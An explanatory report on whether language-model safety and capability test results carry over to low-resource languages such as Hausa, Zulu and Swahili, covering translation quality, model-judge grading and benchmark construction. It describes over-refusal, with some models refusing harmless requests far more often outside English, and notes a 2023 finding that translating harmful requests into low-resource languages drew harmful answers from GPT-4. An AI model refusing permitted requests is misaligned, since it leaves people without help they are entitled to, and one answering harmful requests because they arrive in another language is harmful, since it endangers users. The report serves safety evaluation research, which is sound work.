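# Do Language-Model Safety and Capability Evaluations Carry Over to Low-Resource Languages?

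## What it means for a test result to carry over to another language

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in text, which also lets it answer questions, translate and hold a conversation. Developers and outside researchers test these models before and after release. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as how many exam questions it answers correctly. Safety evaluations measure how it behaves when, for example, someone asks for help with a crime or describes symptoms that need urgent medical care. Most of these tests are in English, but many users write in other languages. A good English result is useful to a Hausa speaker only to the extent that it transfers, meaning that it also holds in Hausa. Sometimes results don't transfer. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach got harmful answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, just by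 translating the requests into languages such as Zulu.

### Low-resource languages

People speak some 7,000 languages, and most of them have hardly any text online. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text and labelled data each had. For unlabelled text, from which models learn a language, it counted Wikipedia pages. For labelled datasets, in which people have attached the right answer to each example (such as whether a comment is abusive), it counted entries in two large catalogues of language data.

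| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Swahili, Hausa, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Thai, Indonesian, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
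| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 languages have virtually no digital text. Class 1 languages have some text but almost no labelled data, and class 2 languages also have a small set of labelled datasets. Class 3 languages have a strong web presence but not enough labelled data to match. Classes 4 and 5 both have plenty of text and differ mainly in how much of it is labelled. Zulu and Swahili are in class 2. The full list that Joshi and colleagues put online also places Hausa in class 2 and Thai in class 3.

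The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text is available in it. Dutch has about 29 million native speakers and Somali about 18 million, but in 2020 Dutch had two million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. African languages also differ from one another in this way. *AfrIFact* (2026) gives figures for one large web corpus in which Hausa has roughly a quarter as much text as Swahili, though it has about as many speakers (77 million, against somewhere between 71 and 106 million). Shona, with 11 million speakers, has slightly more text than Yoruba, with 46 million. Speaker counts also differ between sources. Joshi and colleagues gave Swahili 18 million speakers, a fraction of the *AfrIFact* figure, probably because most people who speak Swahili learned another language first. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* warns that some databases count only native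 speakers and others count everyone.

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. Zulu, Swahili and Hausa fit this definition. Thai falls in between, with a good deal of text but less labelled data.

Researchers define "low-resource" differently. Some safety studies apply the term to any language that makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which includes Swahili. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) treats Swahili as a middle case because developers can find more safety data for it than for Hausa. Both classifications are defensible because they measure different shortages, and a language can be short of one resource but reasonably supplied with another. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority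 World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) distinguishes between shortages of text, of tests, and of the institutions and trained people who could produce more of either.

### Why the training is mostly in English

Developers build an assistant in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next word in trillions of words of text, which gives it nearly all of its knowledge and its command of languages. Safety training comes afterwards and uses far less data. People or other models write and rank answers to sample requests, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred answers so that it refuses harmful requests but still answers harmless ones. Both stages are mostly in English, because much of the available text is in English and so are most of the sample requests, rankings and existing datasets for safety training. Adding a language to safety training also means finding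 and paying raters who speak it. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 20 multilingual models and found that only five came with a report of safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) in several languages. A model can therefore speak a language reasonably well without having had safety training in it.

Text is heavily skewed toward English, which was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). English often makes up a much larger share of training data. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) lists 82.5% for EuroLLM-22B, but 30.1% for BLOOMZ, which its developers designed to be multilingual. Most developers publish no such figure. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric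 Development* (2026) estimates the shares for open models by having each one generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and counting the languages, on the assumption that they reflect the training data. By this estimate, too, English makes up a much larger share of the training data than of Common Crawl.

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that African languages together account for less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a widely used collection of more than four billion non-English documents. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) pools three corpora, which together contain 2.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swahili, 0.5 billion of Hausa and 0.35 billion of Zulu. FineWeb2's English counterpart has about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 5,000 times the Swahili total and 40,000 times the Zulu total, though these ratios depend on how words are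 split into tokens.

Developers can reduce the imbalance between languages when they mix the training text. A common method picks text in language *L* with a probability proportional to |*L*|^(1/τ), where |*L*| is the number of words available and τ, the "temperature", is a number the developer chooses. At τ = 1 every language gets its natural share, and as τ rises the shares even out. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) applies this method to a mix of English and Southeast Asian languages, including Thai. Raising τ from 1 to 1.21 lowers the English share from 94.3% to 89.7%, a figure chosen to match the English share in Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023. At that setting, a language with a thousandth as much text as English gets about a three-hundredth of the English share. Past a certain point, though, increasing a language's share means repeating its text. To reach about a billion tokens per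 language, *AfriqueLLM* repeats its Hausa text up to three times and its Zulu text up to four.

### The parts of an evaluation

In every evaluation, a model answers a set of items (questions or requests), and a grader decides whether each answer is correct, harmful or a refusal. The grader may be an answer key, a clinician or a second language model (a "model judge"). The score is a number that summarizes the grades, such as the percentage of correct answers or the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that received an answer graded as harmful. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule.

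When someone moves a benchmark from English into Zulu, they intend to change only the language the model has to work in. But they also rewrite every item, and the grader now has to handle Zulu.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Asking whether an English result "carries over" can mean at least three things.

That a test result carries over to another language can mean that the model behaves as well in that language as in the original. This is the meaning that matters to a patient or a health ministry, and it concerns only the model.

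It can also mean that the translated test still measures the same thing. Suppose an English item asks where to buy "snow", a slang name for a drug, and the translator uses the ordinary word for snow. The request is now harmless, so a model's answer would not be evidence about its safeguards. The fault is in the item, and improving the model would not fix it.

Carrying over can also mean that the English score predicts the score in the other language. This matters when nobody has run the test in that language, which is most of the time. This kind of carrying over concerns the pattern across many models, and it can hold even when every model behaves worse in the other language. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in Zulu than in English, for example, one could predict each Zulu score perfectly by subtracting 20 from the English score.

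Models with similarly high English scores can perform very differently in other languages. Azime and colleagues compared models from 2024 and 2025 on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. Four of the models were practically tied in English, with averages between 79.5 and 81.0. Their averages over the African languages were 43.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 52.6 for Gemma 3 27B, 66.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 67.0 for GPT-4.1. Choosing among the four by their English scores would have been little better than choosing at random, even though their African-language averages differed by as much as 23.5 points. The differences may well be smaller among newer models, but these figures can't show whether they are.

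### What goes into a language gap

The language gap is a model's score in English minus its score on the matching test in the other language. It is tempting to read the whole gap as a fact about the model. A better reading is:

observed language gap = real difference in the model + change in the items + grader error + sampling noise

Each term compares the other language with English, so it can be positive or negative, and bad items or a bad grader in the English test distort the gap just as a bad translation does. The sum is useful for classifying errors, but its terms may not be independent. For instance, a clumsy translation may lower a weak model's score more than a strong model's, in which case the first two terms affect each other.

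The first term is the one everybody wants to know, but on safety tests it combines caution with language ability. A model that barely knows a language may respond to a harmful request with text too garbled to help anyone. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that tests based on free-form answers often confuse grammatical failure with safety. A garbled answer does no harm today, but it isn't evidence of caution, and the model may give a fluent harmful answer once its grasp of the language improves.

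*Promoting health equity through linguistic justice* (Han, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to translate 442 Chinese and English questions from medical licensing exams, then tested four models on them, the newest being Gemini 2.5 Flash. Compared with the originals, accuracy fell by 0.73% in Portuguese, 4.64% in Hindi, 7.24% in Bengali and 10.29% in Arabic. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are less reliable in those languages, but concede that translation errors may have widened the gaps. We cannot tell from accuracy alone how much of the Arabic drop comes from the models understanding Arabic less well and how much from questions that no longer made sense once translated.

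A careful procedure does not guarantee equally good test items in every language. Onuoha and colleagues cite UbuntuGuard, a 2026 benchmark built around African safety policies, which used the same translation and checking steps for Hausa and Swahili. The Swahili policy texts scored 93.30 for translation quality, while the Hausa texts scored 66.37, below the minimum the benchmark's makers had set. A model that does worse on the Hausa version was therefore also given more poorly translated instructions.

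An automated grader can be far less accurate in one language than in another. Mustafa and Wu report a test of WildGuard, a program that flags harmful text, on languages spoken in Singapore. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful text it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 78.89% on Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.32% on Tamil. Anyone who used WildGuard to grade a chatbot's Tamil answers would probably miss nearly all the harmful ones and conclude that the chatbot was safe in Tamil.

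The English score can also be wrong. In the AfroBench-Lite results, Llama 4 got 11.2% on English knowledge questions and 15.8% on the African-language versions. These questions have four options, so blind guessing would earn about 25%. Most likely, the scoring program often failed to find the chosen option in the model's answer. The scores are therefore not good evidence that Llama 4 knows more in languages such as Wolof and Oromo than in English.

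Some tests are so small that sampling noise makes their results imprecise. LSR, a 2026 test of refusals in West African languages, has 14 requests per language. It found refusal rates of about 90% in English and 40% in Hausa, a gap of 50 points. If each rate rests on one answer per request, a single changed answer moves a rate by about seven points, and the usual 95% margin on the gap is about 30 points either way. A real gap is therefore very likely, but it could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 points.

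A higher score in a low-resource language does not necessarily mean that the technology works better in that language. Mustafa and Wu describe a shared competition in hate speech detection in which the best system had an F1 of 0.85 in Bodo, the language with the fewest resources of the four, and 0.81 in English. However, the Bodo items were easier, and the people who labelled them agreed with one another much more often. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.633, compared with 0.366 for English.

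Two scores give one equation with four unknowns, so separating the terms requires more evidence. Speakers of the language can check the translations, qualified people can regrade a sample, and evaluators can test more items.

### How little anyone has tested

Two literature reviews suggest that researchers seldom test whether results carry over to other languages. Yong and colleagues recorded the languages studied in nearly 300 papers, then excluded 28% as not really about safety. Of the remaining papers from 2024, 118 covered only English and 35 covered at least one other language. Chinese came up about a tenth as often as English. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so readers could easily assume that the findings apply to language models in general.

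Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, looked instead for existing work. Their search found about 1,500 records. Removing duplicates, filtering by keyword and screening for relevance (partly with a language model) left 50 studies on low-resource and multilingual safety worldwide. They name three benchmarks for African languages, including LSR and UbuntuGuard. Translation remains the main way of making the datasets. They considered only studies written in English, so they will have missed some locally published work, and neither review could include companies' unpublished tests.

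Capability testing seems to be further along than safety testing. Of the benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, nine of the ten for capability centre on low-resource languages, compared with seven of the 27 for safety. This somewhat overstates the lead of capability testing, because they chose those ten as examples of good method rather than at random, but that choice doesn't affect the safety figure. The safety resources that do exist also have gaps. Onuoha and colleagues audited 21 that cover Hausa, Swahili or French, examining each language separately, and found no natively written material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

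## Rebuilding a test in another language

To test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests in Bengali, an evaluator needs a set of such requests. The cheapest way to get one is to run an English test through a translation program. Evaluators can also pay more to have Bengali speakers correct the translation, adapt it to local life or write new requests. The test tends to become more realistic as it moves further from the English original, but its results become harder to compare with the English ones.

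Most test makers combine these methods. Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, eight contain only items from native speakers, two are pure translations from English, two are wholly machine-generated and 25 are mixtures. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed language tests of all kinds from 2021 to 2024 and found that 61.4% involved no translation. But the most common languages were ones like Chinese, Spanish, French and German, and low-resource languages were much rarer.

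### What a translation has to preserve

A translated test item has to keep the original's harmful intent and its severity, and even a fluent translation can change either one. If the intent is lost, as when the drug slang "snow" becomes ordinary snow, a grader who checks only for refusals will count a sensible answer as a failure. If the translation sounds more violent than the original, models may refuse it more readily and so appear safer.

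Tests for over-refusal are even easier to spoil in translation, because they rely on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. If the other language has no such idiom and the translator writes "stop", the request no longer looks dangerous and almost any model will pass. If the translator instead uses the word for killing a person, the result might be nonsense, or something that a model has good reason to refuse.

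A translated math problem must preserve the numbers and the meaning of the small words around them. If "at least" becomes "at most", the answer changes even though every number is still correct. Medical questions require the same care with doses and units, and they also depend on exact terms. A literal translation of "stroke" might mean a blow, and one everyday word may cover several symptoms that a doctor would want to separate. A translator may also replace a patient's plain words with textbook terms, which changes how hard the question is.

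### Machine translation

Machine translation keeps the structure of a test. Each new item has the same answer or label as its English original, so evaluators can compare a model's answers item by item in the two languages. Researchers have built safety tests this way since at least 2023, when *All Languages Matter* introduced XSafety, which covers 14 kinds of safety problem in ten languages.

Translations tend to be least accurate in languages with little text. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked random samples of safety prompts that a language model had translated without further help, and found errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay prompts.

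Harmful text causes a further problem when the translator is a language model with safety training, because the model may refuse to translate it. According to Mustafa and Wu, ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content for SafetyBench, a Chinese and English test, and altered some of the unsafe answers, so the test makers switched to Baidu Translate. If test makers drop the items that a translator refuses, the translated test loses its worst requests and becomes milder than the English one.

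In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) recorded such failures. They started with 2,113 items from seven English sources.

| Source | Items | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Harmful requests |
| JBB-Behaviors | 200 | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests |
| WildJailbreak | 250 | Harmful and harmless requests, many in disguise |
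| XSTest | 450 | 250 harmless requests that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones |
| WildChat | 370 | Real conversations with a chatbot |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Mathematics problems |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | Competition mathematics |

The target languages were Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Hindi, Persian, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Turkish. Most of these have plenty of text and none is African. Researchers often class Bengali as low-resource, but the results give little direct evidence about Hausa or Zulu.

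Before translating the whole collection, Al Sahili and colleagues had a reasoning model (GPT-5.4 Thinking) draft three sets of instructions. One gave priority to the format, one to what the item tests, and one to fluent wording. They tried each set with five translation models on 70 items in Thai. They called a translation structurally valid if it was complete and in the right format, with its numbers in place and no sign of a refusal. They chose GPT-5-mini with the instructions that stressed what the item tests, which produced 68 valid translations out of 70. With the same instructions, GPT-5.1 produced 70 valid translations, but it would have cost about $145 for the whole collection instead of $97. GPT-4o produced only 65, and its failures included refusals.

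In the full run, 978 translations of WildChat and WildJailbreak items, about one in seven, failed. Al Sahili and colleagues had GPT-4o translate these again from the English, so that gaps in the first attempt could not carry over. This fixed 392 of them. Later rounds reduced the failures to four, three in Bengali and one in Polish, which left the two sources 99.94% complete. The other five sources have no comparable record of failures and repairs.

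An item can pass the format checks even if its meaning has changed or it was never translated. A language detector found that 274 of the accepted items, or 1.2%, were still in English. Of these, 179 came from XSTest, whose items are short single questions. Al Sahili and colleagues marked these items and left them out of their comparisons. Including them would have made models look more consistent across languages than they are, because the models would have answered the same English question twice.

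### Correction by native speakers

The usual remedy is to have native speakers edit the machine translation, which keeps the pairs and removes many errors. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, did this for MMLU, a widely used exam with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They started with Google Translate, partly because language models tend to favour text they generated, so a test translated by GPT might inflate GPT's scores. Native speakers then edited 36.9% of the translations they reviewed.

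A benchmark advertised as human-checked may have had very little checking. *Global MMLU* accepted volunteers' work in a language once they had supplied 50 questions, and volunteers edited an average of 362 questions per language, under 3% of the exam. Human correction is scarcest in the low-resource languages, where machine translation is most likely to go wrong. Of the 13 languages that Singh and colleagues class as low-resource, Swahili and Yoruba have professional translations commissioned by OpenAI, and Amharic, Sinhala and Telugu have some volunteer corrections. The other eight, including Hausa, Igbo, Shona and Somali, have only the machine translation.

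Better translation doesn't always raise scores. In French, the models Singh and colleagues tested generally did better on human translations than on machine translations, but in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both from 2024) did much better on the machine-translated version. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models' Yoruba training data was largely machine-translated. Another possibility is that machine-translated Yoruba stays closer to English phrasing, which would help a model that works best in English. In either case, a machine-translated test can overstate how well a model handles Yoruba as people write it.

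Editing can also change how strong a request is. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) had speakers of seven Southeast Asian languages edit Google's translations of 600 English prompts and the responses to them. The editors could make the wording ruder or more harassing where that sounded more natural. The edited text is probably closer to what people type, but a Thai insult that is nastier than its English original no longer strictly matches it.

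The main obstacle is cost. At the $18 an hour that Tasawong and colleagues paid, and assuming two minutes per item, checking the whole collection of Al Sahili and colleagues would cost about $14,000, compared with $97 for the translation.

### Translating back into English as a check

Evaluators who can't afford bilingual reviewers often use back-translation. A second program translates the translated item back into English, and they compare the result with the original. Al Sahili and colleagues did this for up to 100 items per source and language, using a translation model unrelated to the one that produced the items. Average similarity for the seven sources ranged from 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

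Back-translation can make a good translation look bad, because translating the text back adds new errors. It can also miss a serious error. If a program translates the drug slang "snow" with the ordinary word for snow, the back-translation will be "snow" again and the item will pass, although it no longer mentions drugs.

Some evaluators also use programs that estimate translation quality directly from the original and the translation. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports that these scores differed by only about 0.06 between the best and worst of its six languages, and concludes that translation quality is unlikely to explain the differences it found between them. That inference is weak because, as Al Sahili and colleagues point out, the scores aren't calibrated across languages. The paper's lowest score went to Chinese, even though translation programs have an enormous amount of Chinese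 text to learn from, while in Al Sahili and colleagues' collection the highest went to Bengali. The scores can help to find the worst translations within one language, but similar scores in two languages don't show that the translations are equally good.

A more direct check is whether harmful prompts are still harmful after translation. Al Sahili and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, label 1,213 safety prompts as harmful or benign in English and in all 11 translations, without showing it the other versions. Gemma gave the translation the same label as the English prompt 92.6% of the time, but it labelled 6.7% of the prompts it had found harmful in English as benign in translation. Much of this disagreement is probably Gemma's own error, since its labels differed from the official ones on 11.3% of the English prompts. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower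 on the translations, which gives a rough idea of how many labels translation changed.

Gemma rated the translations much more favorably when it saw each one next to its original, judging that 99.6% preserved the intent or the mathematical content. Model judges tend to be lenient in such comparisons, so the blind labels are better evidence. In every language, at least 98.6% of the numbers in the mathematics problems reappeared in the translations, though this check can't detect a changed condition.

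None of this replaces bilingual reviewers. Al Sahili and colleagues plan a human check of 15 items per language but have not completed it. Even if reviewers find no errors in a language's 15 items, a sample that small could not rule out an error rate as high as 18%.

### What the translated collection showed

Al Sahili and colleagues used the collection to test two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same items in every language. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

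| Measure | Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe XSTest requests refused | Llama | 97.5 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 69.5 |
| | Qwen | 81.5 | 80.8 | 83.9 | 75.1 |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | Qwen | 6.4 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| Harmful WildJailbreak requests refused | Llama | 28.9 | 42.2 | 32.2 | 20.0 |
| | Qwen | 18.9 | 18.9 | 58.9 | 24.4 |
| MATH-500 problems solved | Llama | 44.0 | 36.4 | 31.0 | 28.3 |
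| | Qwen | 74.0 | 70.7 | 62.0 | 58.6 |

The two models went wrong in different ways. In nine of the 11 languages, Llama refused significantly fewer unsafe XSTest requests than it did in English. Qwen refused about as many unsafe requests as in English, but two to four times as many harmless ones. A single safety score would have hidden this difference. In mathematics, both models did significantly worse in Bengali, Hindi, Persian and Turkish, but their French and Spanish scores were within four points of their English ones.

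Bad translation probably explains only a small part of Llama's 28-point drop in Turkish. In Gemma's blind check, 7.1% of harmful prompts became benign in Turkish. Even if all of those changes were real and Llama answered every one of those prompts, they would account for about seven points.

The results for disguised requests are harder to interpret. On WildJailbreak, Llama's refusal rate rose from 28.9% to 56.7% in Bengali, and Qwen's from 18.9% to 60.0%. When the models did answer, their non-English answers were also less harmful. Al Sahili and colleagues suspect that the models follow long role-play instructions less well outside English, rather than being more cautious. They also cut off every answer to a safety prompt at the same number of tokens. Many other scripts take more tokens to express the same content, so some non-English answers probably stopped before they reached anything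 harmful.

### Localisation

Some items, such as questions about US law, fit badly in another country however well someone translates them. To measure how common this is, Singh and colleagues had at least three people review each of 2,850 MMLU questions. The reviewers judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required knowledge of a region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

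The share was 68% in the humanities but only about 5% in medicine (19 of 350 questions). The low figure for medicine is encouraging for anyone translating a medical exam, but the reviewers looked for things such as customs, landmarks and slang. Their definitions didn't mention treatment guidelines or drug availability, so a question they judged culture-free could still have a different right answer in Nigeria than in the United States.

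Singh and colleagues also compared how 14 models ranked on the full sample with how they ranked on each type of question. The models changed places 5.7 times per language on the culture-bound questions and 3.4 times on the culture-free ones. Part of this gap is expected because the culture-free questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall one. The gap was small in low-resource languages, at 3.7 changes against 3.3.

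Localisation means rewriting an item to fit local usage, places and customs without changing what it tests. Ning and colleagues partly automated it for *LinguaSafe*, which has 45,000 entries in 12 languages. A program first translates an English item. A language model then checks the translation against requirements such as local fit and unchanged harmful intent, and rewrites it if it falls short. Human reviewers correct the result. The procedure reduced the share of items with errors from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay, which left faulty items four times as common in Bengali as in Malay.

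Localised items also match their originals less closely than translated ones do. Mustafa and Wu describe a dataset, CultureGuard, that replaces US Social Security numbers with Aadhaar numbers, the Indian equivalent. A model may know much less about Aadhaar fraud, and the Indian version would then be a different test of its safeguards. Localisation isn't cheap either. Professionals were paid between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt the toxic prompts in RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages.

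Localisation can't add harms that the English test never included. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) makes this point about translated tests and instead defines 25 kinds of harm for each country from its own institutions, online platforms and laws. Mustafa and Wu give examples from another benchmark, IndoSafety, of Indonesian harms missing from the widely used lists, such as regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the national philosophy.

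A test built from local material can match users' preferences better than a translated one. Wu and colleagues compared how 30 models ranked on various tests with how they ranked on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. For Chinese, a test made from real Chinese exam questions had a correlation of 0.68 with users' votes (1 would mean the same order), compared with 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU and 0.49 for human-translated MMLU.

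This is weak evidence for local tests, though it is often cited as support for them. It comes from one language, Chinese, which is high-resource. With 30 models, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The Chinese exam also has different questions from MMLU, so something other than its local origin may explain the difference. Two translated tests had higher correlations in Chinese than the local one did. ARC, a set of science questions translated with Google Translate, reached 0.82, and the mathematics test MGSM reached 0.86. A test's subject seems to matter at least as much as whether it was translated.

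### Writing new items in the language

Native speakers can write about things that no English test contains. Mustafa and Wu describe BengaliMoralBench, for which 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items on matters such as etiquette during power cuts. But a test written by native speakers can still be unbalanced. AraSafe has 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

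Researchers take some "native" data from existing text instead of writing it themselves. Ning and colleagues collected much of theirs from online forums and social media, then used two safety classifiers to select the harmful parts. These posts show how people express hostility in a language, but they aren't requests to a chatbot. A classifier that performs poorly in the language will also discard harmful text that it fails to detect, so the resulting dataset may contain mostly the kinds of harm that existing safeguards already catch.

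GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, and Zindi, an African data-science platform, built the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark by inviting people to make language models misbehave in African languages. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks. The organisers removed near-duplicates, had several language models score the rest, and kept those that reliably produced a failure. The benchmark came out on 29 July 2026 with 4,216 tests. Swahili accounts for 33.4% of them, Hausa for 21.6%, Yoruba for 14.1%, Igbo for 9.3% and Zulu for 6.4%, followed by Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan.

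This is a lot of material for languages that had almost none, but it doesn't yet show whether evaluations carry over to them. The organisers published no scores for any model, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. They kept only attacks that worked, so a failure rate on this benchmark would not show how often a model fails in ordinary use. It would also tend to make models that nobody attacked during the contest look safer than they are, since the tests target other models' weaknesses. Some parts of the benchmark are also small. Unsafe medical advice makes up 7.7% of the tests, so if that share is the same in every language, only about 20 of the medical tests are in Zulu.

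The biggest drawback of writing new items is losing the item-by-item comparison with English. Scores depend heavily on how hard the items are, even within one language. Mustafa and Wu cite three Chinese-language safety tests on which ChatGPT's attack success rates were 1.6%, 3.1% and 53%. If a new Hausa test gave 53% and an English one 3%, the difference could come entirely from the items.

The same doubt applies to some of *LinguaSafe*'s results, because part of its data differs from language to language. On its measure of unsafe behaviour, where lower is better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English, 24.0 in Bengali and 5.9 in Thai. Claude may have been more cautious in Thai, where it was also more likely to treat harmless requests as dangerous, but the Thai items may also have been easier to recognise as harmful.

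Native writing and pairing can sometimes be combined. For one part of *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong and colleagues had native speakers choose 1,338 local topics and write safe and unsafe prompts about them in both their own language and English. For another part, they listed things that people should not do in each country, had GPT-4o write English responses to requests that encouraged them, and paid translators to produce the local versions. Four people labelled each item and disagreed more about these cultural items than about general ones. For example, they disagreed about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was acceptable, even though it is legal (insulting the family isn't). Items without a clear majority got the label "sensitive".

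The pairs let Tasawong and colleagues separate the effect of language from that of subject. They tested safeguard models, which flag harmful text, and scored them from 0 to 100. On prompts, scores fell by 5.4 to 6.1 points on average when the language changed from English to a Southeast Asian one. They fell by about 36 points when the subject changed from general topics to the list of local taboos, in English as well. Local names and festivals alone caused no such drop, so the models seem to have difficulty knowing what is unacceptable in a country. The 36-point figure is probably an overestimate, because the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe. That left fewer harmful prompts in that part, and this kind of score falls when harmful items are rarer, even if the model is just as good at spotting them.

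If a health ministry can afford only one kind of test, corrected translations are better for measuring a language gap, and native items are better for finding failures that an English test would not reveal. Writing every item in both languages serves both purposes, but it requires people who write well in each. Tasawong and colleagues could not find annotators who met their standard for Laos, Cambodia, Brunei or East Timor, so they left those countries out.

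## Grading answers in languages with few qualified graders

Grading a multiple-choice exam takes only an answer key. But if a mother describes her baby's fever in Hausa and the model replies with two paragraphs of advice, the grader has to read Hausa well and know some medicine. Few people can do both, so evaluators often have another language model grade the answers.

### How people and model judges grade

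Human graders work from written criteria. In a safety test, an answer might count as unacceptable if it helps or encourages someone to commit a crime, and as a refusal if it complies with no part of the request. The labels are separate because a model can answer acceptably without refusing, for instance by giving harmless background. Ideally, several people grade the same answers independently, which shows how much a grade depends on the grader.

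A model judge receives much the same material in a prompt. The prompt sets out the judge's role, the criteria and the format of the verdict, then gives the question and the answer. The judge returns a verdict such as "correct" or a grade from 1 to 5, often with a short reason.

A language model used as a judge learned its languages from the same uneven mix of text as the models it grades. If a model writes poor Telugu because its training data contained little Telugu, a judge with similar training may well misgrade its answers. Evaluators therefore need to compare the judge's grades with human grades in each language.

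### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest check is raw agreement, the share of answers to which the judge and a person gave the same label. It can make a poor judge look good when one label is much more common than the other. If a person finds 5 harmful answers among 100 and the judge approves all 100, they agree on 95% of the answers even though the judge missed all 5 harmful ones.

Kappa corrects for this:

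kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their overall proportion of each label. For the judge that approves everything, chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts needed to calculate kappa for a real judge. Two models each answered 400 Japanese safety prompts, and both the judge and people graded the answers.

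| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Both found the answer acceptable | 319 | 370 |
| Both found it unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Only the person found it unacceptable | 40 | 19 |
| Only the judge found it unacceptable | 0 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Chance agreement | 74% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Share of unacceptable answers the judge caught | 51% | 37% |

For the first model, the human graders accepted 79.75% of the answers and the judge accepted 89.75%. Chance agreement is 0.7975 × 0.8975 + 0.2025 × 0.1025, or about 0.737. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.737) / (1 − 0.737), or 0.62.

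The judge agreed with people more often on the second model, but its kappa was lower. Unacceptable answers were rarer there, so chance agreement was already 90%, and the 19 unacceptable answers that the judge missed lowered kappa more. Because kappa depends on how common each label is, comparing kappas from two languages is risky if the model misbehaves more in one of them. The full counts are more informative. They show that the judge never marked an acceptable answer as unacceptable but missed half or more of the unacceptable ones. Used alone, it would have put the failure rates at 10% and 3%, while people put them at 20% and 8%.

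### The joint test in ten languages

The Japanese counts come from a test that government AI safety institutes and similar bodies jointly ran through an international network. The participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They worked on the test up to February 2025 and published a paper on it in January 2026. They mainly wanted to develop a common method for multilingual safety tests and to see how well a model judge performs.

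The institutes tested two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full English set had 251 jailbreaking prompts (which try to override a model's instructions), 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The institutes produced over 6,000 new translations, though some languages got only part of the set. A third model graded the answers, then people graded them, and the human grade counted where the two differed.

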